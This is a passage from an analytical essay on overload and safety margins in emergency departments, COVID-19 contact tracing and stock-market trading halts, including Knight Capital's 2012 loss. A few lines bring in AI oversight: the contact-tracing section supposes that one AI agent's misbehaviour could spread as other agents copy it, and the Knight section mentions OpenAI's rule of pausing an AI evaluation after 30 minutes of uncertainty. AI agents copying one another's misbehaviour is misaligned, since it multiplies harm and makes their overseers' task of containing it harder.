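| 6 hours | 1.6 | 1.3% |
| 9 hours | 1.9 | 1.5% |
| 12 hours | 2.1 | 1.7% |

The wait may not have caused all of this difference. Sicker patients tend to stay longer because they need more tests and are more likely to need a ward bed, and health records don't include everything that makes a doctor worry about a patient.

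In a study of 187 Californian hospitals, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing days instead of patients. *Clinical and Operational Effects of Emergency Department Crowding*, a systematic review, summarises their results. They counted a day as crowded if a hospital's ambulance diversion hours were in the top quarter for that hospital. Among 995,379 admissions, the odds of dying in hospital were 5% higher for patients admitted on crowded days, equivalent to an estimated total of about 300 extra deaths.

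The 5% increase is much smaller than a doubling, partly because it averages over everyone admitted on a crowded day, including those who got a bed quickly. Crowded days may also bring sicker patients, for example during a flu outbreak. Still, the two study designs have different weaknesses and both show an increase in deaths, so crowding probably causes some deaths, though fewer than the ONS ratios alone would imply.

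It is also unclear how long a wait has to be before it does harm. *Emergency Department Boarding and Mortality*, a meta-analysis, found no significant increase in hospital deaths among patients who boarded for up to six hours, but a higher death rate after longer waits. Definitions of boarding in the studies it combined ranged from one hour to 24 hours.

In England, the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM) estimates that long waits were associated with 15,860 extra deaths in 2025. It assumed one extra death for every 72 of the 1,141,944 people who spent 12 hours or more in a major emergency department while waiting for admission. That ratio comes from patients who waited eight to 12 hours, so RCEM considers the estimate conservative. The estimate is conservative only if the waiting caused the deaths. If half of the association came from sicker patients waiting longer, the estimate would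 fall by half.

Given these numbers, the free-fall evening may have been less safe than it appeared. ONS's patients did not need immediate care, and a saturated department puts off patients of this kind. If 40 people aged 80 each waited 12 hours instead of two, and the wait caused the whole difference in the table, the expected number of extra deaths would be about 0.35, with roughly a 70% chance of none. An extra death might happen weeks later, on a ward or at home, and nobody could tell that the wait had caused it. A department could have many such evenings without seeing an adverse event that it could trace to them.

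### Whether coping hides the shortage

Resilience engineers generally regard this kind of improvisation as a strength. In *Dynamics of How Adaptive Practices Bring Resilience to Emergency Departments*, Morrison watched junior doctors deal with several acute patients arriving at once and found that they regularly changed how they worked while treating them. In *Emergency Department Crowding*, Morrison and Wears simulated a department caught in vicious cycles and found that either fewer limits on beds or staff who were better able to cope could make it more resilient.

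That result could also be worrying, because if coping can stand in for beds, a hospital short of money has a reason to rely on it. Cook and Rasmussen point out that a full hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients, so going solid can be profitable as long as nothing goes badly wrong. They also describe how organisations gradually accept more risk when staff go slightly past what everyone considers safe and no accident follows. The hallway beds in the free-fall department fit this account.

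The critic's claim that managers don't know about the shortage is less convincing. Senior managers in Cook and Rasmussen's hospital were allocating beds themselves. RCEM counted 1,688,555 waits of 12 hours or more in England's major emergency departments in 2025, so the people in charge of the health service must have known about the crowding.

Staff who cope well mask how close the department is to free fall, as Woods's theory predicts, and a count of long waits doesn't reveal it. Hidden beds have the opposite effect and make a hospital look fuller than it is. Managers who know that beds are being hidden may then discount a genuine warning.

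Understaffing was also only part of the problem. More emergency nurses would have helped on the free-fall evening, especially with keeping track of patients, but they would not have emptied the critical care bays, because the patients there needed beds elsewhere in the hospital. Overload explains what happened between 15:00 and 22:00, but the remedy lay largely outside the emergency department.

Whether coping is a strength depends a good deal on the kind of surge. Nemeth and colleagues distinguish a short influx, which borrowed staff can handle, from a continual excess of patients, which requires more space and more permanent staff. A hospital that handles a continual excess with borrowed staff and corridor beds uses up, on ordinary days, the reserves it needs for surprises. The free-fall department was back to normal by 22:00, but its normal operation already included keeping patients in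 the hallway.

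## Contact tracing when infections outgrow the tracers

Infected people whom contact tracers haven't reached often infect others, so cases missed this week add to next week's cases. A patient waiting in a hospital corridor, by contrast, may get sicker but usually doesn't create more patients. An AI agent's misbehaviour might multiply as infections do if other agents copied it. During the second wave of COVID-19 in autumn 2020, infections outgrew tracers' capacity in several countries within weeks.

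When someone tests positive, a tracer phones them, tells them to isolate and asks who they were close to while infectious. In the UK, the infectious period was often taken to start two days before symptoms (Littlecott, Herd and colleagues, 2023, *Effectiveness of testing, contact tracing and isolation interventions among the general population*). Tracers then call each contact and ask them to stay at home, ideally before they infect anyone else.

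Tracers have little time to reach contacts. *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (Contreras, Dehning and colleagues, 2021) puts the generation time, the typical gap between one infection and the infections it causes, at four days. A call made after that takes as much of a tracer's time as a prompt one but prevents far fewer infections.

### A threshold above the tracers' capacity

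A simple model shows what happens when tracers fall behind. Suppose tracers can handle K cases per generation. A case they trace infects R1 other people on average, and a case they miss infects R0, where R1 is below 1 and R0 is above 1. If the number of cases I is larger than K, the next generation will have

R1 × K + R0 × (I − K)

cases. Setting this equal to I gives the number at which infections neither rise nor fall:

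I* = K(R0 − R1) / (R0 − 1)

With K = 100, R1 = 0.8 and R0 = 1.4, the threshold I* is 150 cases. If there are 140 cases, the 100 traced ones lead to 80 new infections and the 40 missed ones to 56, so the total falls to 136. If there are 160 cases, the 100 traced ones still lead to 80 new infections, but the 60 missed ones lead to 84, so the total rises to 164.

| Generation | Cases, starting at 140 | Cases, starting at 160 | Share traced, starting at 160 |
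|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 160 | 63% |
| 1 | 136 | 164 | 61% |
| 2 | 130 | 170 | 59% |
| 4 | 112 | 188 | 53% |
| 6 | 77 | 225 | 44% |
| 8 | 49 | 298 | 34% |

Growth speeds up above the threshold because the tracers still handle only 100 cases and so miss a rising share. Cases grow by 2.5% in the first generation and 20% in the ninth, and the rate gradually approaches the 40% expected with no tracing. The number of cases above the threshold grows by a factor of R0 each generation. It starts at ten, so the increase could easily be mistaken for random variation in the first week or two.

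The threshold is higher than the tracers' capacity. Between 100 and 150 cases, tracers miss some people in every generation, but infections still fall and the tracers eventually catch up without help. However, a sudden influx can push a health department in this range over the threshold, for example if it has 110 cases and travellers bring in 50 more.

In this model, margin is the threshold minus the current number of cases. A health department would find it hard to measure because the threshold depends on R0, the number of people an undetected case infects, which nobody can observe directly.

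Stopping the rise in cases is not enough to get back below the threshold. Suppose cases have reached 300 and a lockdown holds them there for a month. If people then return to their earlier behaviour, the next generation will have 360 cases. Suppose instead that a stricter lockdown cuts R0 to 0.9 and R1 to 0.5. Cases fall from 300 to 230, then 167, then 110. If the government lifts the lockdown at 167, infections start rising again, but if it waits one more generation, until cases reach 110, tracing can keep them falling.

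Waiting to hire also means having to hire more tracers. At 160 cases, infections would fall if the tracers could handle 107 cases per generation instead of 100. Eight generations (about a month) later, they would need to handle nearly 200.

The model optimistically assumes that tracers deal promptly with the cases they can handle and abandon the rest. If they instead work through cases in order of arrival, every case is late. With 120 new cases per generation and a capacity of 100, the backlog reaches 100 after five generations. Each new case then waits a full generation for its first call, by which time most of the benefit of tracing is gone.

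### The model of Contreras and colleagues

Contreras and colleagues built a more realistic model, based on Germany. It divides infected people into a hidden pool that behaves like everyone else and a traced pool that isolates. People move from the hidden pool to the traced pool when testing or contact tracing finds them.

The default version of the model assumes some distancing, so each hidden case infects 1.8 others, compared with about 3.3 without any precautions. Each day, a tenth of the people with symptoms who are willing to be tested get a test. About a third of infected people have no symptoms or avoid testing. Tracers find 66% of the contacts without delay, and people in the traced pool infect only 0.36 others each. Every day, 15 infections arrive from abroad, so the virus never disappears. Tracers can find at most 300 infected contacts per day, which corresponds to about 718 observed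 cases per day across the country.

Infections can get out of control in two ways. First, people can have so much contact that testing and tracing can't compensate even with unlimited staff. With the default values, this happens when each hidden case infects more than about 1.9 others (95% range 1.4 to 2.7). Second, new cases can exceed the tracing capacity. Below that capacity the system is metastable, meaning it recovers from small disturbances but not from large ones.

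Contreras and colleagues tested this with an influx of 4,000 hidden infections, most of them within a week, to imitate people returning from summer holidays. With a capacity of 718 cases a day, the tracers contained the outbreak, but with a capacity of 470 they lost control of it. Smaller influxes could have the same effect if they came too close together. At the higher capacity, the tracers could cope with a single influx of about 3,300 infections. When an influx of that size recurred every six weeks, they lost control after the second, and when it recurred every three months, after the third, because case numbers had not yet come back down from the previous influx.

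Even without an influx of infections, a small change in behaviour can overwhelm contact tracing. When Contreras and colleagues raised the number of people infected by each hidden case in their model from 1.8 to 2.0, cases grew slowly for about 100 days, then reached the tracing limit and shot up. An official watching the figures might blame whatever the public had done that week, although its behaviour had not changed for more than three months. The slow growth followed by a sharp rise resembles the two phases of decompensation.

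The hard limit on tracing and the assumption that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else are both simplifications. The 66% also looks optimistic. In England in early October 2020, tracers reached only about 58% of the contacts people had named, and they typically took three days. Belgium traced 76% of registered high-risk contacts between September 2020 and December 2021, according to *Key performance indicators of COVID-19 contact tracing in Belgium*. Neither figure includes contacts the infected person forgot or chose not to mention.

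Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues (2021) got a similar result with a different kind of model in *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*. They simulated ten million individuals with a limit of 1,000 tests a day. When each infected person would infect slightly fewer than 2.5 others without intervention, testing and tracing stopped the outbreak. Slightly above 2.5, about half the population eventually caught the disease. They also simulated 30-day lockdowns of varying strictness and found a sharp boundary between success and failure. A lockdown slightly too lenient to succeed still reduced cases, but when it ended there were slightly more suspected cases than tests, and the outbreak took off again.

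Scarselli and colleagues point to Italy's second wave as a partial match for their model. Cases there grew faster than exponentially for a time, while the share of positive tests rose. The model predicts this pattern when testing runs short, but people mixing more as autumn went on could also have produced it.

Contreras and colleagues recommend keeping a safety margin below the limits. For a country already past those limits, they discuss a "circuit breaker", a short and fairly strict lockdown that brings cases low enough for tracers to take over again.

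### Ireland in October 2020

Weekly figures from Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) show how quickly its contact tracers fell behind. The table's figures for the first week come from the *COVID-19 Testing & Contact Tracing Update* (2020) of 15 October, and the rest come from HSE's next two updates. The last median covers 21 to 27 October.

| Week | Tracing calls made | Median time to complete tracing | Close contacts per case |
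|---|---|---|---|
| 6–12 October | 22,984 | 2 days | 5.2 |
| 13–19 October | 27,726 | 3.8 days | 4.4 |
| 20–26 October | 41,552 | 1.8 days | 3.9 |

In the second week, tracers made 21% more calls than in the first, but the median tracing time nearly doubled. Demand rose more than the number of calls, which reflects only the work tracers managed to do. Multiplying the number of tests by the share that came back positive gives roughly 5,500 positive results in the first week and 8,200 in the second, an increase of almost half. With a median of 3.8 days, nearly half of the tracing took longer than the four-day generation time that Contreras and colleagues assumed, not including the time needed to get a test and a result.

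HSE then stopped tracing contacts for part of its queue. It texted 1,971 people whose positive results had come back between 16 and 18 October, asking them to warn their own contacts and send those contacts to a doctor for a test. The Irish Times' *Covid-19 Explainer* reports about 3,600 cases over those three days. HSE still handled the elderly and schoolchildren itself, and estimated that it was skipping calls to about 8,000 close contacts.

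Niamh O'Beirne, who led testing and tracing at the HSE, told a parliamentary committee that this was the only viable way to deal with the newest cases quickly and "reset our system", and apologised to the people affected. O'Beirne said that from 23 October tracers were again reaching all close contacts within 24 hours of learning of a case (Oireachtas, *Covid-19 Contact Tracing*, 2020).

There was a good argument for this load shedding. Calls about the oldest cases prevent the fewest infections, so dropping them lets tracers reach the contacts of new cases in time. It also moved HSE closer to the simple model's assumption that tracers handle some cases promptly and abandon the others. The harm depends on how many of the 1,971 warned their contacts. HSE planned to call them all to find out, but by then the contacts' most infectious days would probably have passed.

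Dropping these cases was only part of the recovery, since tracers also made about 50% more calls the following week. HSE borrowed staff from human resources and environmental health and asked each patient fewer questions. From 21 October it also notified contacts by text, as announced in its second update. Demand eased too, with the share of tests that were positive falling from 7.3% to about 5.7%, according to HSE's update of 29 October. The strictest national restrictions began only on 22 October, too late to explain much of that fall. The figures don't show which change mattered most. Contacts per case may have dropped partly because the shorter interviews missed some contacts.

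Committee members asked why HSE had not hired more tracers over the summer. Ireland had found tracers quickly in the spring by borrowing many of them from universities, the army, the tax office and other parts of the health service, but their employers needed them back, and they returned to their normal work when cases fell. HSE began recruiting in August and was adding 60 to 70 tracers a week in October, when it had just over 300. At that constant rate, the workforce would grow by about 20% in the first week and by a smaller percentage each week after. Calls had been growing by about 26% a week since early September.

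### North Dakota and Minnesota

North Dakota's daily cases rose from about 300 in late September to about 2,260 on 13 November. By 20 October, officials needed up to three days to tell people that they had tested positive, the Associated Press (2020) reported. The state moved 50 National Guard soldiers from calling contacts to making these notifications. According to KVRR's *North Dakota Positive COVID-19 Patients Told To Self-Notify Close Contacts*, public health officials stopped calling close contacts except in health care, schools and universities, so other people who tested positive had to notify their contacts themselves.

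Two days later, the soldiers had cleared the backlog of 800 people, according to the Associated Press. The state had achieved this partly by no longer trying to reach contacts before they infected others, although telling infected people promptly is still useful because they can then isolate. Judged by its backlog, the programme seemed to have recovered, but cases kept rising for at least three more weeks. The North Dakota Department of Health resumed tracing for everyone in December, once active cases were falling.

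The Spirit Lake Tribe, whose reservation is in the same state, set up its own programme in late September with help from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It employed members of the community as tracers, who often knew how to find someone whose phone number was wrong. Matthias, Charboneau and colleagues report in *Notes from the Field* that the programme reached 80% of 317 infected people within 24 hours. Weekly infections in the tribe levelled off at 520 to 600 per 100,000 people, while the state's rose from 455 to 1,137.

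Fast tracing may have kept the tribe's infections level, but the tracers may also have been fast because infections stayed level. The programme had only about 40 new cases a week throughout, so it never faced the growth that overwhelmed the state's tracers. The tribe also gave households groceries and protective equipment, and housed people who had nowhere to isolate, which may have limited the spread as much as tracing did.

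Olmsted County, Minnesota, had about 130 cases waiting for an interview on Friday 13 November and 751 by midday on Sunday, according to MinnPost's *COVID-19 surge has Minnesota contact tracers overwhelmed* (2020). Testing had fallen behind, and many delayed results arrived almost at once. These cases were already old when they reached the queue, so even a much larger team would have called many of the contacts too late. The county asked people who tested positive to help with their own investigations.

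### How much tracing reduced transmission

The threshold model assumes that tracing works well when tracers have enough time. The best evidence on this comes from an accident in England. Public Health England passed test results to the tracers in an old Excel file format that holds at most 65,536 rows. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, the files cut off results beyond that limit, and nearly 16,000 cases reached the tracers late. The people who tested positive still got their results on time, but nobody called their contacts. By chance, some areas lost many more cases than others.

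*Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) compared 315 local areas and found that infections and deaths later rose more where more cases had gone missing. Fetzer and Graeber attribute at least 126,836 extra infections and 1,521 deaths to the error, but caution against taking the exact figures at face value. In the version published in 2021, they estimate that proper tracing was associated with 63% fewer subsequent infections than late tracing.

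They also found that tracing got worse in the areas that had lost more cases. This is the feedback in the threshold model, in which missed cases produce new ones that take up the tracers' time. By contrast, *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing* found that if an interruption never pushes cases above the tracers' capacity, tracing can bring the outbreak back under control once it resumes.

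Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes*, studied the same error by following individuals and found much less harm. They compared 15,285 delayed cases with 43,742 others from the same days. Tracing typically finished six days after the test for the delayed cases and three days after it for the rest. The delay should matter most for people exposed to contacts whom nobody had called. These people became infected at similar rates, about 5.8% in the delayed group and 5.7% in the other. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar.

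Among people who lived apart from the person who might infect them, 7.9% became infected in the delayed group, compared with 5.9% in the other group. That difference amounts to roughly 28 infections among 1,388 people, who made up only about a fifth of those exposed. Most of the rest lived with the person who might infect them, and a phone call does little to stop the virus spreading within a home.

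Each study has a weakness that could explain part of the gap. Findlater and colleagues could count only contacts whom someone had named, so they would have missed an infection passed to a stranger in a pub. Tracing was also slow in their comparison group, so they measured the effect of making slow tracing slower. Fetzer and Graeber's method captures infections among strangers, but infections were already rising faster in some regions than in others, and they may have attributed some of that growth to the error. Their lower estimate implies eight extra infections per delayed case, which is a lot for an average delay of about three days, even allowing for several further generations of spread. The true effect probably lies in the very wide range between the two estimates.

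Systematic reviews haven't much narrowed the uncertainty about how well contact tracing works. Littlecott and colleagues found seven real-world studies of contact tracing for COVID-19 among the general population. Most studies in their wider review of testing, tracing and isolation reported less transmission, but none had a low risk of bias, and the reviewers drew no firm conclusion about the size of the effect. In *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing to Reduce Transmission of Infectious Diseases*, Nunns, Febrey and colleagues (2026) call the evidence across diseases inconsistent. They rate Fetzer and Graeber's study as moderate quality and Findlater and colleagues' study as weak. Another review, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, found 12 modelling studies that reported a modest benefit and one natural experiment that didn't, and judged the evidence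 inconclusive. It rated the natural experiment, apparently Findlater and colleagues' study, as high quality.

Tracing can also fail for reasons unrelated to the tracers' workload. Shortly before the Excel error, a report endorsed by the UK government's scientific advisers concluded that the English system was having only a "marginal impact" on transmission. It attributed this to low engagement with the system and the likelihood that many people weren't isolating when asked, problems that more tracers would not have solved.

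If tracing is that weak, there is no threshold. If a traced case infects 1.1 others instead of 0.8, for example, infections grow by 10% per generation even when tracers reach every case, and overload only makes them grow faster. Ireland may have been in this position, because its tracing calls were already rising every week in September, before the delays of mid-October. A larger team would have kept tracing prompt for longer and probably slowed the wave, but people would still have had to meet fewer others or isolate more reliably to reverse it.

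## Knight Capital and the trading halts that buy time

Contact tracers had about four days to reach someone before the next round of infections. On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had a few minutes at most to stop a faulty program before it did serious damage. It ran for about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. Stock exchanges face the same problem of speed, so their computers halt trading automatically. These halts have been used long enough to give some idea of when a pause helps.

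### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was due to start a new scheme for small investors' orders on 1 August, so Knight wrote new code for the router. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the company, describes what went wrong.

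Knight intended the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, the function would send orders without limit if switched on. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

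Knight installed the new code in stages starting on 27 July, and a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's internal systems began sending emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The emails gave staff almost an hour and a half of warning, about twice the length of the incident.

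When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks and owed $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74.

Technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. They probably suspected the new code because the trouble had started on its first day, and undoing the latest change is often a sensible first response. But those servers still had the old code, so new orders started Power Peg there too.

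### What staff could see and who could stop it

As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the router couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. It also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Knight's monitoring tool raised no alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember the limit to notice that the account had passed it. The tool itself also became overloaded and fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate.

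The SEC faults Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router, so they were evidently able to do it. Knight had no procedures for responding to a serious incident. Without a rule, someone would have had to decide to cut off a major part of the business before knowing what was wrong. The staff tried to find the fault first, as OpenAI's responders did on 19 July 2026.

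An automatic limit would have needed no such decision. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so at that rate they would have passed the account's limit in under a second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds, and Knight would have lost about $7 million if losses were proportional to the size of the positions. OpenAI's new rule of pausing an AI evaluation after 30 minutes of uncertainty would have been far too slow for Knight, which was losing about $10 million a minute on average.

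Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. In 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above a preset limit. When Knight's compliance staff reviewed its controls under that rule, they mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that these worked. They didn't ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

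Overload explains little of this. The SEC's order doesn't describe a backlog or a shortage of staff, and more people looking for the fault might have ended the incident some minutes sooner but not prevented most of the loss. A second person checking the installation, or someone assigned to read the emails, could have prevented the whole incident. Earlier, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had accidentally used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but missed the chance to examine broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

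### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Two years before Knight's loss, an automatic pause helped end a much larger disturbance, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes.

Much of the selling was in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large companies. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which summarises the official investigation, reports that one fund manager's program sold about 35,000 contracts in those 13 minutes. Meanwhile, in a fund that tracks the same index, waiting orders to buy had fallen to about a quarter of that morning's level. Such orders are part of a market's margin in Woods's sense, because they absorb selling before it moves the price much.

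At 2:45:28, a safeguard at CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades, stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. CME had designed it for cascades of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a set level. Those sales can push the price low enough to trigger more stop-loss orders. According to FIA, a futures industry association, traders could still submit new orders during the pause. When trading resumed, selling eased, more buyers came in and the price began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling for another six minutes as the price rose.

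CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery. CME has an interest in saying so, and we can't tell from one event what would have happened without the pause, but the timing fits well. The recovery was incomplete. FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before.

The five-second pause was enough because the problem was largely a temporary shortage of buyers. A person can't investigate anything in that time, so most of the traders who used the pause probably relied on programs. A joint committee advising the two US market regulators thought the pause had worked well but could be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

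The pause also covered only futures. Individual shares kept trading, and about 14% of securities fell at least 10% below their 2:40 price, some to one cent.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

Regulators responded with automatic pauses for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that rules the SEC approved in June 2010 required exchanges to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Price bands, known as Limit Up-Limit Down, later replaced these rules. The bands prevent trades too far above or below a share's recent price, and trading in the share pauses if its price stays at the edge of the band.

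These bands respond to a share's price, whoever is trading it, while the limit that Knight lacked would have responded to Knight's own orders and positions. A faulty program can lose a great deal of money without moving any one price very far. Only 37 of Knight's 154 stocks moved more than 10% in price while Knight made up over half of the trading.

The crash had also exposed a gap in the market-wide halts, which US exchanges introduced in 1988 after the Dow fell 22.6% in a day. By 2010, the first halt required a fall of 10%, which the market didn't quite reach. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the crash came after 2:30 p.m., when that halt could no longer start.

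*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the circuit breaker rules that replaced the earlier system in 2012. A fall in the S&P 500 of 7% from the previous day's close stops trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day and cannot start at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

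A computer receives a new value of the index every second and compares it with the three levels. When the index crosses one, the computer sends a message and the exchanges stop trading, without anyone having to decide that the market is in trouble.

### The halts of March 2020

The new rules first stopped the market in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The 7% halt took effect on four days in less than two weeks:

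| Date | Halt began | Largest fall during the day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The mechanism promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities each time, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. CME didn't receive the automatic message, so its staff listened on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand. This took about a minute each time, while traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts. That delay was harmless, but Knight's router would have made almost 90,000 trades in a minute.

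It is less clear how much the halts calmed the market, since the index fell further after all four. The MWCB Working Group concludes that they calmed it and did no harm. The group consisted of the stock exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so it was judging its own members' rules. It reports that prices became steadier after trading resumed. In its conclusions, the group says they became as steady as in January, but in its more detailed analysis it finds that ordinary shares became only as steady as on other turbulent days that spring.

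*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* examines how trading changed around the halts. Prices were more volatile immediately after reopening, and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. This suggests that the halts brought buyers back, which matters more than a few minutes of volatility.

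A halt can do this only if people are willing to buy at roughly the current price. Much of the fall in stock prices in March 2020 reflected real news about the pandemic. MIT finance professor Hui Chen questioned whether exchanges needed to stop trading so often during that kind of shock, according to the university's Sloan business school.

### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

Chen is also a leading proponent of the most serious objection to these halts, which is that they can cause the falls they are meant to contain. Economists call this the magnet effect. A trader who fears being unable to sell during a halt may sell before it starts, which pushes the price closer to the trigger and gives other traders a reason to sell too.

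*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market that has a trading halt with one that doesn't. As prices approached the trigger, trading increased sharply and prices became much more volatile, and this volatility made the halt more likely. The paper reports that market data support these predictions.

Studies of China's market-wide halts in January 2016 also support the objection. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at a small group of shares that rose to their daily upper limit while the market was collapsing. By one measure, the pull towards that limit was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of a market-wide halt. These traders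 were rushing to buy, so the fear of being locked out can apparently drive buying as well as selling.

The evidence from March 2020 mostly points the other way. The WFE, a trade association of exchanges, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. This may not contradict Chen and colleagues, because their prediction is about volatility. If buyers hold back too, each sale moves the price further, and volatility can rise without anyone rushing to sell.

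The MWCB Working Group's argument against a magnet effect is weaker. The group reasons that prices weren't especially drawn to 7% because they kept falling after the 7% halts. But the magnet effect concerns how quickly prices reach the trigger, and their movement afterwards is little evidence of that. The group's better example is 11 March, when the index fell 6.07% without triggering a halt. There were also only four halts to study, and three of them began within six minutes of the opening. On 16 March, the index crossed the trigger after one second, so there was hardly any approach to observe.

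Research on limits for single shares is divided too. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) found no consensus among earlier studies. Two studies of Taiwanese shares reported a magnet effect, though one found only weak evidence of it for falling prices, while a study of US bond futures found that prices tended to reverse. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that traders became more cautious near a limit, especially when prices were falling. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) reports the opposite for days when the market crashed, with buyers vanishing and sell orders soaring as shares neared their lower limit. However, panic could have produced the same pattern without any limit.

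The length of the halt may explain part of the disagreement. In 2016, a US advisory subcommittee cited evidence from China that selling intensified near the 7% level, as traders tried to finish before the market closed. A similar pattern followed the first US halt, on 27 October 1997, when trading stopped for 30 minutes after the Dow had fallen 4.5%. When trading resumed, the index fell quickly to the next trigger, which closed the market for the day. Many in the industry thought the second trigger was too close to the first and might have encouraged selling. Traders have much less to fear from a 15-minute halt than from a closure, so the magnet effect in today's US market is probably weaker near 7% than near 20%. No US fall has yet triggered the 20% halt.

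### What makes a pause useful

An automatic pause needs a trigger that a computer can measure, and someone has to choose its level. US exchanges took several attempts to set theirs. The fall that stopped trading in 1997 had been matched or exceeded on 11 days since 1945, and SEC staff found little sign that the market had been running out of buyers. The exchanges raised the first trigger to 10%, which proved too high in 2010, and later lowered it to 7%. The S&P 500 fell that far during a trading day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021, so unnecessary halts should be rare.

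South Korea has a trigger that trips much more often. Its "sidecar" suspends orders from trading programs for five minutes after share-index futures move 5% and stay there for a minute. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports that by late September 2026 it had tripped 49 times that year on the main market, compared with 26 times in 2008. Im notes that it is hard to tell from the trigger alone whether the market faces a real threat or a brief imbalance caused by one large trade.

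Stopping also has to be safer than carrying on. In a halted stock market, investors can't sell, but they can cancel their orders, and nobody takes on new losses by accident. An emergency department can't pause like this, because patients get sicker while they wait. Knight could have stopped safely by disconnecting the router, which would have delayed some customers' orders, a small harm by comparison. Instead, its staff returned the servers to an earlier state that they assumed was safe but that contained the fault.

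If systems are closely linked, the stop has to cover all of them. After the 2020 halts, options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had reached the public record after trading should have stopped. The Korean sidecar leaves futures trading and ordinary investors' orders untouched, so prices can keep falling while program trading is paused. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* that on 28 and 29 July 2026 the sidecar tripped early in the day and prices kept falling until a full halt.

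Finally, people have to be able to use the time a halt gives them. US exchanges open a conference call when a halt looks likely and keep it open until trading has resumed. They accept new orders during the halt, then hold an auction that matches waiting buyers and sellers at a single price. They also rehearse in four industry-wide tests a year. In March 2020, shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt. The MWCB Working Group attributes this partly to practice, although the market had also fallen more gradually that time and all the shares had already been trading before the halt.

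Korean critics doubt that five minutes gives traders enough time to change their minds. They argue, Lee reports, that unfilled orders build up during the suspension and flood in afterwards. Others defend the system, arguing that an overheated market was bound to fall and no pause could have prevented that. Volatility continued into the autumn. On 15 October, the smaller Kosdaq market triggered both a sidecar and a full halt, and it had regained more than 5% by the following afternoon, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026). On 6 November, the main index fell 8% within three minutes of the opening and trading stopped for 20 minutes. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) counts this as the Korean exchange's tenth full halt of the year. Neither episode shows whether prices would have fallen further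 without a halt.

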